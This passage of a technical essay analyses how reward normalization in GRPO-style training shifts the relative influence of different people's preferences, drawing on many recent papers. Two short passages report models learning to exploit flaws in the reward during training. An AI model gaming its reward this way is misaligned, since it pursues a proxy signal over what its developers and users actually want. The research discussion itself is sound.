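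Changing the share of prompts on one topic can change which response wins on a prompt about an unrelated topic. Suppose that, on some Q prompt, Ana prefers x to y by 1 and Ben prefers y to x by 0.9. If half of all prompts are on P, Ana's preference is worth 0.69 and y wins. If only a tenth are on P, her preference is worth 1.26 and x wins.

As with expected ranges, Ana loses weight when the topic she cares about most becomes more common, so she would like the reference distribution to contain mostly Q prompts. Ben would like mostly P prompts.

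Ana's weight also depends on how the developer averages her spread across prompts. Averaging her standard deviations gives her a weight of 0.80 when half the prompts are on P and 1.54 when a tenth are. Averaging her variances gives her less weight in both cases, because it counts her high-stakes prompts more heavily in her spread.

A training batch is a poor source for P because the mix of prompts changes from batch to batch. Suppose the developer draws eight prompts at random from the half-and-half mix. About 93% of batches will have between two and six prompts on topic P, and over that range Ana's weight falls from 0.92 to 0.57. With 128 prompts per batch, her weight would still range from about 0.64 to 0.75 in 95% of cases, even if the developer knew every prompt's variance exactly.

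Developers also choose training prompts for what a model can learn from them. They may add difficult problems, or discard prompts on which all the sampled responses got the same reward. These choices can help training, but they would change how much Ana counts relative to Ben for no reason either would recognize. It would be better to measure spread on a separate collection of prompts, in proportions that reflect what people ask or that the people concerned have agreed on.

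### What the training experiments found

Researchers have compared per-prompt, batch-wide and no division many times, nearly always with one reward rather than several people's. Their results conflict.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence for dividing by a separate scale for each prompt, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on grade-school problems, sampling eight answers to each. For the first 100 steps, all the methods performed alike. By step 300, per-prompt division had raised training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, compared with no division, and it also did better than batch-wide division. The gap then narrowed but didn't close.

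Their explanation involves curvature, which is how quickly the best direction for improving the model changes as training updates the model. Where curvature is low, training can safely take longer steps. Under simplifying assumptions, including that each problem has a single correct answer, Ge and colleagues prove that a prompt's curvature can't exceed a fixed multiple of its reward variance. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the steps on low-variance prompts, where long steps are safer. Curvature and variance had a correlation of 0.41 when measured at the same point in training, and almost none when measured at different points.

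The advantage depended on having prompts of varied difficulty. When Ge and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on harder problems, per-prompt division again did best on a separate test and no division did worst, though they ran this only once. On a set that the larger model had already mostly solved, the three methods scored within one standard deviation of each other over three runs.

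*Part I* makes a different recommendation. Liu and colleagues trained models with four and eight billion parameters on batches of 128 prompts with eight responses each, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from batch-wide normalization, training became more stable and more effective on easy problems but changed little on hard ones. They explain that the model soon answered nearly all the easy problems correctly, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it made the updates very large.

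That explanation fits the batch-wide divisor better than the per-prompt one. If 99% of the answers in a batch are correct, the batch-wide standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies rewards by about 10. In a group of eight with both correct and incorrect answers, dividing by the group's own standard deviation multiplies them by at most about 3. Yet Liu and colleagues also found that subtracting each prompt's mean and dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation worked better than dividing by each prompt's own, on both easy and hard data. They report most of these results as curves, which makes the size of the gain hard to judge. In further support of batch-wide normalization, they cite REINFORCE++, another training method, for the argument that optimizing too much within single prompts can encourage a model to exploit flaws in the reward.

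Other experiments are smaller, and several favour no division at all:

- *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared the three methods and found no significant difference in test performance or in how fast the responses grew longer. The developers chose to normalize over minibatches, which are portions of a batch, because of the difficulty bias.
- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. With 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it. With three billion, it was 0.84 and 0.86.
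- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to express how uncertain it is. Removing the division raised its score by 0.06 on average.
- In GDPO's tool-calling experiment, which combined a reward for correctness with one for format, Liu and colleagues found that removing the division from GRPO left the gains in correctness intact, but the model failed to learn the format.

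Differences in models and data could explain much of the disagreement. Per-prompt division seems most useful when prompts vary in difficulty and many remain unsolved, but the Countdown result shows that it can seriously harm a small model. A developer would have to test it on their own task.

None of these experiments shows whether to normalize each person's rewards per prompt. With one reward, dividing by a separate scale for each prompt changes how far the model moves on that prompt, but not which response it moves towards. Ge and colleagues found that updates on different prompts barely affected each other at the start of training, although they interfered more later, so at least early on, the division mainly affects how fast the model learns. But when Ana and Ben disagree, dividing their rewards separately can reverse the direction, so the model learns to give y instead of x.

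A developer can get the benefits for training without changing anyone's relative weight by multiplying each person's rewards by a weight from the pooled scale, adding them up, and then letting GRPO normalize the total. The final division still changes how much one prompt counts against another, and the person with the largest differences in reward affects this most. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the variance of one makes up 91.1% of the variance of the total. If that reward were Ben's, prompts on which Ben cared a lot would have large divisors, which would shrink the training signal there for Ana too. Dr. GRPO avoids this but may learn more slowly on some tasks.

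### When people rated different prompts

So far, Ana and Ben have had the same prompts. In many datasets, each person compares responses to a different selection of prompts, or even writes their own. If the developer measures each person's spread on the prompts that person rated, the reference set differs between people.

Two new users, Eva and Finn, might have identical reward functions on P and Q prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 on P and 0.5 on Q. Eva happened to rate only P prompts, and Finn only Q prompts. Normalizing each user's rewards over their own prompts gives Eva a weight of 0.5 and Finn a weight of 2. Finn has four times Eva's weight only because he was given less important prompts, yet if they later disagree by the same amount about a response to a new kind of prompt, his preference will prevail.

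This also makes the scale easy to manipulate. If people choose their own prompts, Eva can raise her weight without misreporting any preferences, by rating hundreds of responses to questions she hardly cares about.

Survey researchers have long had a related problem, because some people agree with almost any statement and some use the ends of a rating scale more than others do. *Standardization in psychological research* (Fischer and Milfont, 2010) describes a common correction called ipsatization, which subtracts each respondent's own average over all the questions and sometimes also divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average is meant to remove the tendency to agree. Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to remove the tendency to give extreme answers, and it is the only one of the two steps that matters when rewards are summed.

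The correction assumes that differences in spread come from how people use the scale rather than how they feel. Fischer and Milfont note that researchers have no objective measure of anyone's true attitude, so it's hard to tell whether a response style has affected the answers. They quote an earlier researcher, Hicks, who wrote that a respondent's ipsatized scores are "independent of, and not comparable with, the scores of other individuals". If we standardized the body measurements of a mouse and an elephant, they warn, we might conclude that the mouse has the longer tail.

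A developer who adds normalized rewards makes the kind of comparison that Hicks warned against. This doesn't rule out normalization as a convention for sharing influence, but it undermines the idea that normalizing reveals how strongly people feel. Fischer and Milfont recommend estimating response styles directly where possible, instead of removing them without knowing how large they are. For example, a developer could ask everyone to rate a few responses whose quality isn't in dispute and see who uses the ends of the scale.

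Normalized scores can also mislead a developer who uses them to group people. Fischer and Milfont standardized 150 students' answers to a 50-question personality questionnaire and checked whether they could still recover its five underlying traits. Three of the five scored below 0.95, the threshold for good agreement, and the lowest scored 0.77. It would be safer to cluster similar users first and normalize afterwards.

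Surveys usually give everyone the same questions. When people have rated different prompts, the developer can come closer to this by using each person's reward function to score the same set of prompts. If the functions are accurate and the set is half P and half Q, Eva and Finn both get a weight of 0.69.

But Finn never compared responses to P prompts, so his function has to extrapolate. Fitting methods often pull rewards towards zero where data are scarce. Suppose this lowers his estimated standard deviation on P from 2 to 0.4, and Eva's on Q from 0.5 to 0.1. Finn's weight is then 2.21 and Eva's is 0.71, so he still has about three times her influence, because missing data on the high-stakes topic distort the weights much more than missing data on the other one.

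Pulling each person's function towards the average user's, instead of towards zero, would bring the two weights closer together. It would also make an unusual person's weight depend partly on what other people care about. The most reliable solution is to collect some comparisons from everyone on the same prompts, chosen to cover the topics in the reference distribution, and to measure spread on those prompts. Where that isn't possible, the developer could compute each person's weight from several plausible fits and avoid relying on any weight that varies widely between them.

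## Choosing the policy that produces the responses, and when to stop updating the scale

Even when Eva and Finn rate the same prompts, their weights can be misleading because the responses are all very similar. The sampling policy, which is the model or mixture of sources that writes the reference responses, determines which differences the developer can measure. Training also changes the model at every step, so a developer who keeps measuring spread on the model's new responses keeps changing people's weights.

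### Where the responses can come from

The simplest source of responses is the starting model, before reinforcement learning. The developer samples from it once, and the reward functions usually score its responses fairly reliably because annotators compared similar texts. But if earlier training already made the model give Ana what she wants on nearly every prompt, her rewards hardly vary, so normalization gives her a large weight at the start of the new round.

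Per-prompt methods such as MO-GRPO and GDPO normalize rewards over responses from the model being trained. These responses require no extra compute because training already generates them, and they are the ones the model is currently choosing between. However, the weight each person gets changes whenever the model changes.

A developer can also collect responses from several models, hoping that their habits differ. Human writers can supply answers that models rarely give, although a reward function fitted to model responses may score human texts badly. Or the developer can ask a model for varied responses. This set can include rare but important alternatives, but how often they appear depends on the developer's request, not on how often users would see them.

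### How a uniform model inflates a weight

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want secular comfort. Ana values a religious reply 2 higher than a secular one, and small differences in wording add variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ben cares only about length, and his rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so his weight is 1. If a share q of the sampled replies are religious, Ana's standard deviation is

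$$s_{\text{Ana}} = \sqrt{4q(1-q) + 0.01}$$

| Religious replies | Ana's standard deviation | Ana's weight | Weighted value of a 0.2 difference in wording | Weighted value of religious over secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 4% | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

If the model never writes a religious reply, the developer measures Ana's views on wording only. A difference of 0.2 in Ana's rewards for wording then counts for more than a difference of 1.9 in Ben's rewards. If those small differences are errors in Ana's fitted reward function, training favours whichever wording the function overrates.

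The same weight causes a different problem if the developer keeps it and the model later learns to write religious replies. Ana's preference for one is then worth 20, which Ben could never match. Somebody who prefers secular replies by 2 would have the same inflated weight, so uniform responses favour people on both sides of the religious question over people who care about something that did vary in the responses.

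A reward with a small spread can still be informative. Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on a choice between 50 options with three rewards. All three favoured the same options on average, but the noise added to them had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also had a fraction of the first subtracted from it. With eight samples at a time, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO learned from all three. Here the reward with the smallest spread was the most accurate, so raising its weight helped. The standard deviation alone can't show whether a reward function is precise or has nothing to measure.

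### How uniform are model responses?

The bereavement example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which compares the variety in people's preferences with the variety in models' responses. It draws on a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses. Three of these differed along a known dimension of human values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

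Their analysis focuses on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores.

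Only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. If every prompt were alike and the samples were independent, 15% of sets would correspond to about 4% of individual responses, as in the second row of the table above. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

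When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to generate four responses "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They also tested whether developers could learn people's preferences from each kind of data, using PRISM, an existing dataset with responses from 21 models. With PRISM's original responses, it was difficult to steer a model towards the different values using any of four common training and prompting methods. All four worked substantially better with deliberately varied responses from one model. Sampling from more models therefore seems to help little when the models share the same tendencies.

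This evidence has limits for choosing a reference set. Zhang and colleagues studied how well developers can learn preferences, not how they should weigh them, and models may vary more in length or tone than in values. The models leaned less towards secular and self-expressive answers in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi. GPT-4o misclassified 9% to 20% of the responses whose values were known. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should repeat the measurement on the current model, in the languages its users speak.

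Adding varied responses lowers Ana's weight, because her rewards now spread more widely. She loses influence over wording, which she hardly cares about, but on the religious question her preference is still worth twice a typical difference for Ben. The exact share of religious replies matters less once both kinds of reply are common. Raising it from 4% to 25% more than halves Ana's weight, while raising it from 25% to 50% lowers her weight by only 13%.

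The developer also needs varied responses in the comparisons used to fit the reward functions. If Ana never had to choose between a religious reply and a secular one, her reward function may score them alike, and its scores would then have a small spread even over a varied reference set.

### When training satisfies somebody

Suppose now that Ana's reward is 1 if she finds a response satisfactory and 0 if not, and that the share of satisfactory responses, p, is the same on every prompt. Her standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As training improves the model, her weight rises if the developer keeps measuring it on current responses:

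| Satisfactory responses | Ana's standard deviation | Ana's weight | Groups of eight with no variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 10.1 | 92% |

Meanwhile, Ben remains satisfied with half the responses, so his weight stays at 2. On a prompt where Ana accepts only x and Ben accepts only y, the two responses tie at first. But Ana's weight rises as the model satisfies her more often on other prompts, so x wins by 3.3 to 2 when the model satisfies her 90% of the time, and by 10.1 to 2 at 99%.

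The same formula gives a weight of 10.1 to someone whom the model satisfies only 1% of the time. Updating the scale can therefore protect people whom training neglects, but it gives the same protection to people whom the model almost always satisfies, because the standard deviation is the same in both cases.

Even with a weight of 10.1, Ana doesn't dominate training overall, because the model rarely produces anything she rejects. By Bay and Yearick's result, her total pull on a prompt is proportional to p(1 − p) multiplied by her weight. With the weight frozen at 2, this falls from 0.50 to 0.18 and then 0.02 as the model improves. With updating, it falls from 0.50 to 0.30 and then 0.10. At 99%, updating leaves her with five times as much pull as freezing would.

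### Groups with no variation

If Ana accepts every response in a group, per-prompt normalization would divide zero by zero. Training code such as MO-GRPO's prevents this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation.

Some published formulas leave this constant out. The formulas for GDPO include a constant only in the step that normalizes the final sum over the batch. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to continuous scores for image captions, and its formulas also include a constant only in that step. A developer who copied either set of formulas literally would need to add another constant in the earlier step.

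When 99% of responses satisfy Ana, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both responses that satisfy her and responses that she rejects, and nearly all of those contain exactly one rejected response. Her standard deviation in such a group is 0.33, so her weight is 3.0. Per-prompt normalization therefore gives her a weight of 3.0 in a few groups and no influence in the others, instead of a weight of 10.1 everywhere.

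Zero variance also explains why the advantage doubles in GDPO's example of two responses. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute to the advantage, but when they are 0 and 1, one of the rewards doesn't vary and so contributes nothing.

Liu and colleagues also describe three responses with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one objective and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. GDPO normalizes each objective separately, which gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second. These cancel when GDPO adds them, so the paper's claim that separate normalization would give nonzero advantages is true for each objective but not for the sum. Two people with exactly opposite 0-or-1 rewards still produce a tie, which seems right.

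A larger constant would slow the drift in Ana's weight. Adding 0.1 to her standard deviation would give weights of 1.7, 2.5 and 5.0 at the three stages, compared with 2.0, 3.3 and 10.1. But the effect depends on the unit of her rewards, which is arbitrary. If her rewards were 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, a satisfactory response would count for 9.1 at the last stage instead of 5.0 with the same constant. Setting the constant to a fraction of the person's own standard deviation at the first measurement would remove this dependence on the unit.

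### Training with several rewards

In the experiments on these methods, the rewards represent objectives rather than people. The same algebra applies, but fairness isn't at issue, so a developer may decide that correct code matters more than tidy formatting.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained a Llama model to translate English into Chinese, using a readability reward that mistakenly gave high scores to text in other languages. The untrained model failed to write Chinese 14.7% of the time. This rose to 68.7% under GRPO and 70.7% under Dr. GRPO but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. With an added penalty for text in the wrong language, the failure rate was about 1% under all three methods. GPT-4o-mini then preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's in 74.0% of cases, compared with 71.5% for GRPO's, so equal scales helped most when the readability reward was badly flawed.

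Their instruction-following experiment is closer to a disagreement between people. One reward came from a model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left the scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the correct outcome for two conflicting objectives. But if the rewards represented different people's preferences, equal weights could preserve the starting model's behaviour, which would benefit the people it already suits.

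Drift occurred in the maths experiment for GDPO. Liu and colleagues trained models with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments that models process), sampling 16 responses to each problem. The length reward was much easier to earn, and within about 100 steps nearly every response received it, while correctness fell and then recovered.

After that point, a typical group might contain one overlong response, in which case GDPO puts a gap of 4.0 between a response that meets the limit and one that doesn't. If half the answers are correct, the gap between right and wrong is only 1.9. Each violation of the length limit therefore counts about twice as much as a wrong answer, even though the model has almost mastered the limit. This may help explain why the longest response in each batch kept shrinking under GDPO but began to grow again after about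 400 steps under GRPO.

GDPO also produced better accuracy than GRPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the smallest model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO. In a tool-calling experiment with five runs, a small model's average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its share of correctly formatted responses was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO.

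Liu and colleagues tried to give length less priority, but reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a seven-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. So a weight that seems reasonable may not produce the intended balance when one reward is much easier to earn than another.

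In CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues add the raw rewards, subtract the mean, and divide the total by a number based on the correlations between the rewards. Because all the rewards share this divisor, they keep the relative weights the developer set. For code generation, the weights ranged from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. A seven-billion-parameter model passed all the tests on 24.1% of new problems with CorrGRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. For smaller models, the gains over GRPO were about one or two percentage points. Equalizing the rewards is evidently unnecessary when a developer already has good reasons for the weights, but developers rarely have good reasons for weighting one person's rewards against another's.

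CorrGRPO could also be unstable when people disagree. Hu and colleagues divide by a small constant plus the square root of the sum of all entries in the table of correlations. If Ana's and Ben's rewards are perfectly opposed, the entries are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to zero and leave only the constant as the divisor. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 for Ana and 0 and 2 for Ben. The totals differ by 1, so with a constant of 10⁻⁴ the advantages would be −5,000 and 5,000. In a group of two responses, any disagreement between Ana and Ben has this effect unless the totals tie.

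Equal scales don't keep a model's responses varied either. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without using correct answers, with one reward for agreement between sampled answers and another for the model's confidence. When they added the rewards before normalizing, confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on the updates. Normalizing each reward first fixed this, but training still broke down around step 240 unless they added a penalty aimed at preserving variety. If a developer measured spread on a model that was losing variety, everybody's spread would shrink, and not necessarily by the same proportion.

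### Frozen statistics or updated ones

*Quark Medical Alignment* describes "Reference-Frozen Normalization" for a medical model with many different rewards. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developers sample many responses from the starting model on a separate set of prompts. They compute each reward's mean and standard deviation, keep them fixed throughout training, and limit every normalized reward to between −5 and 5. They argue that statistics measured during training fluctuate most at the beginning, when the model changes fastest, and that these fluctuations make the objective unstable.

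The experiments do not test that argument, because they do not compare frozen and updated standard deviations. They compare ways of adjusting the weights after the scale is frozen. One method kept changing the weights so that every reward contributed equally to the total. The model repeatedly learned easy behaviours, lost them when their weights fell, and had to learn them again. Another method raised the weights of rewards that were below target and lowered those of redundant ones. Senior physicians found 9 severe errors in the answers of the model trained this way to 100 hard cases, compared with 21 for the equal-contribution method. The results are a reason for caution about constant rebalancing. They also show that freezing the scale doesn't keep the weights constant if another rule adjusts them.

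In a more direct comparison, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation on translation data from 2021 and kept them fixed. MO-GRPO, which recalculates them for each group, did slightly better, but neither method neglected one reward in favour of the other. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than measuring it separately for each group.

They also warn that frozen statistics may not suit every domain. For Llama's Chinese translations, normalizing by the standard deviation would weight accuracy 11 times as heavily as readability for social media posts and 24 times as heavily for speech. However, they appear to have scored only one translation per source sentence, so these standard deviations include differences between source sentences as well as between translations of the same sentence. Some of the variation between domains may come from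 differences between source sentences, which the scale should exclude.

A running history falls between freezing the scale and measuring it on each batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, divide users into groups with similar preferences and normalize each group's rewards by the mean and standard deviation of all its past rewards. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, the new advantage is related to GRPO's by

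$$A_{\text{history}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{now}}}{\sigma_{\text{history}}}\,A_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\mu_{\text{now}} - \mu_{\text{history}}}{\sigma_{\text{history}}}$$

where "now" refers to the current responses to one prompt. The last term is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The first fraction restores some of the information that GRPO discards. If the current responses vary a quarter as much as usual for this group of users, the differences between them count a quarter as much.

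With the method, a model predicted which of four films a user would watch next with 65.8% accuracy, up from 63.8%. Training also went better with ten groups of users than with a single history for everyone. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for separate statistics, which is that the error from pooling the mean and standard deviation across users grows with the differences between their tastes. In both works, though, the model writes each response for a particular user, so the problem of deciding between Ana and Ben when they must share one response doesn't arise.

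Continuing the drift example with three equally long periods of training, Ana's weight would be:

| Source of the standard deviation | 50% satisfied | 90% satisfied | 99% satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, frozen | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All responses so far | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Current responses only | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.1 |

For rewards that belong to people, frozen statistics are the better default. They give training one fixed objective, so the developer can compare any two versions of the model on the same scale. Updating the statistics changes the objective, so a series of apparent improvements can lead back to the original model, as in the cycles produced by normalizing over the menu.

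Ana's frozen weight of 2 doesn't become wrong merely because the model has learned to satisfy her, since she still prefers a satisfactory response by as much as before. Frozen statistics do become outdated if the model begins to write kinds of response that the reference set lacked. For example, if the set has no religious replies, Ana's weight is frozen at 10 and stays there even when the model starts writing them. Including varied responses from the beginning prevents much of this problem without letting her weight change at every step.

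Limiting the normalized rewards, as *Quark Medical Alignment* does, can remove a person's influence when the mean is frozen. The frozen mean usually cancels when the developer compares two responses, but not if the limit changes either reward. Suppose Ana's rewards had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start, and training raises them all to between 6 and 8. With a limit of 5, they all become 5, so she no longer has any influence. It would be safer to limit the difference between each reward and the person's current mean on that prompt.

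### Measuring, freezing and measuring again

The following procedure keeps the weights fixed during training but allows the developer to correct them between rounds:

1. **Choose the mix of sources before calculating anyone's weight.** For each reference prompt, a developer might take four responses from the starting model, four from a model asked to vary its values and style, and two from human writers. The proportions are a judgement, so the developer should record the reasons for them.
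2. **Collect comparisons on some of these texts.** People should compare the deliberately varied responses as well as the typical ones, so that their reward functions can tell them apart.
3. **Measure each person's spread.** Score every response with each person's function and pool only the variation within prompts.
4. **Check whether the spread is mostly noise.** Fit two reward functions to separate halves of the person's comparisons. If their scores hardly correlate within prompts, collect more comparisons before using the weight. Until then, a function fitted to similar people is a reasonable substitute.
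5. **Freeze the weights and keep the texts.** During training, apply the frozen weights and let GRPO normalize only the weighted total.
6. **Monitor the current spread without using it.** If Ana's spread falls while her average reward rises, the model is probably satisfying her. If everybody's spread falls and the responses become more alike, the model is probably losing variety.
7. **Measure again on dates set in advance.** The developer should do this between training rounds, and also after any change to the reward functions or the mix of prompts.

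After refitting the reward functions, the developer needs to measure their scale again, even if nothing else has changed, because the new functions may use different units. If Ana's new function is twice her old one, keeping the old weight would accidentally double her influence. The developer can rescore the stored texts to get the new measurement.

The developer needs new responses only when the model can do something that the stored ones don't represent, or when people have started asking different questions. Even then, the developer should keep the old responses and add the new ones to them. If half the set comes from when Ana accepted 50% of responses and half from when she accepted 99%, her weight is 2.3. Using only the newer half would raise it to 10.1. Before training resumes, the developer should show the people affected their old and new weights, along with the responses that caused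 the change.

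## Using fixed points or ranks in place of a spread

Every measure of spread needs a set of responses, which a developer has to choose and keep up to date. Some methods put people's rewards on a common scale without measuring spread. They fix the value of one or two responses, replace rewards with ranks, or multiply people's gains instead of adding them. Each still needs a reference, but that reference may be easier to defend than a whole set of responses.

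### Two anchors

A developer can give two fixed responses, called anchors, the same values on everybody's scale. If the better anchor g gets 1 and the worse anchor b gets 0, then

$$\tilde u_i(a) = \frac{u_i(a) - u_i(b)}{u_i(g) - u_i(b)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{u_i(g) - u_i(b)}$$

Ana's and Ben's weights don't depend on any other response, so they stay the same if the model starts writing z, stops writing w, or produces ten copies of either.

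But the result now depends on which two responses are the anchors. Suppose Ana values x, y, z and w at 1, 0, −1 and 0.5, and Ben values them at 0, 1, 0.5 and −1. With y and z as anchors, the gap is 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so Ben gets twice Ana's weight and y beats x. With x and w as anchors, the gap is 0.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so Ana gets twice Ben's weight and x beats y. The other four pairs can't serve as anchors because Ana and Ben disagree about which response is better. If the developer took y as the better anchor and w as the worse, for example, Ana's weight would be −2 and the sum would reverse her preferences. Ignoring the sign of the gap would prevent this, but the method would then be range normalization over a reference set of two responses.

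Anchors also fail when a person is nearly indifferent between them. A developer might estimate the gap between two anchors, g and b, by asking the person to choose between them 20 times, with other questions mixed in. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated gap is the logarithm of the ratio of g choices to b choices.

| Times the person picks g | Estimated gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.20 | −5.0 |
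| 10 | 0 | undefined |
| 11 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 0.34 |
| 20 | infinite | 0 |

If someone likes the anchors g and b almost equally, changing two of their answers can turn their weight from 5 to −5. Someone who always picks g over b gets no weight, so a very good response and a very bad one also make poor anchors, unless the developer measures the gap through responses in between. Anyone who knows which responses are the anchors can raise their own weight by picking b a little more often.

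Good anchors are therefore two responses that everyone ranks in the same order in a clear majority of comparisons, but not in all of them. They should also answer the same prompt, because the comparisons don't determine the offset in reward between prompts. A developer could average the gap over many pairs of anchors to reduce the noise, but that average is again a spread over a reference set.

### Centring on one reference response

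Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use one reference value for each prompt. They replace the reward r(a) with

$$u(a) = \log \sigma\big(r(a) - r_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The log-sigmoid transformation follows from one definition of the goal of training, which is a model that writes what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a response a should be proportional to its old probability, π₀(a), times the probability that a is good. RLHF usually maximizes expected utility, where u(a) is the utility of a, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty has a strength of 1, the best policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(u(a)), which matches the goal if u(a) is the logarithm of the probability that a is good. If "good" means that a person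 would prefer a to the reference response, the Bradley–Terry model gives that probability as σ(r(a) − r_ref), so u(a) = log σ(r(a) − r_ref).

Adding transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the sum represents the chance that a response is good by every measure. Wang and colleagues combine helpfulness with harmlessness, but the two rewards could also be Ana's and Ben's. In one of their examples, the first response beats the reference 90% of the time on both rewards, and the second does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same total, but after the transformation the first response has the higher total, because 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1.8 times 0.45 × 0.99.

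With range or variance normalization, the number subtracted from each person's rewards cancels out. Here it doesn't, because the log-sigmoid curve bends. Its slope gives the person's weight for small changes:

$$\frac{du}{dr} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{ref}} - r(a)\big)$$

The weight is the probability that the person would prefer the reference response to their current one. Someone whose current response is 2 below the reference has a weight of 0.88, and someone whose response is 2 above it has a weight of 0.12. The method therefore gives more weight to people who are badly served, which seems attractive, but the choice of reference determines who those people are. With z as the reference, Ana's preference for x over y is worth 0.19 and Ben's opposite preference is worth 0.50, so y wins. Ana dislikes z so much that the method treats her as nearly satisfied by either response. With w as the reference,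 the two values swap and x wins.

Centring doesn't set a common scale for the rewards either. Far below the reference, the log-sigmoid curve is almost a straight line, so doubling someone's rewards nearly doubles their influence. In *CSPF* (2026), which uses the log-sigmoid method as a baseline for combining several reward models, the scores are normalized before centring.

The method sometimes still requires sampling. Wang and colleagues use variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and use the 85th percentile of the rewards, so the reference changes if the developer samples from a different model.

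Later methods keep the idea of a level above which improvements count for less. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) sets a threshold for each reward, so that small gains on satisfactory rewards can't hide a very low score on another. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and average over M reference responses:

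$$u(a) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(a) - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with each method and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the results with the starting model. The length-adjusted win rate was 70.8% for their method, 67.0% for range normalization with a running minimum and maximum, and 47.6% for the log-sigmoid method. With a running mean and standard deviation, it was 0.03%, because the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward. One reference response was enough for good performance, although the benefit was smaller under GRPO. These results are a reason to keep rewards within bounds during training, but they provide no evidence about how to divide influence between people, since there was only one reward.

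### The ranking hidden in a pooled fit

The formula used by Fu and colleagues is a predicted win rate against reference responses. Standard RLHF, with its single pooled reward function, also ranks responses by a win rate. Let P(a ≻ c) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to c, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws both responses in each comparison. The Borda score of a is

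$$B(a) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[P(a \succ c)\big]$$

where a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their Borda scores when the pairs are uniformly random. Halpern and colleagues give the version for any D, with a short proof. The fit minimizes

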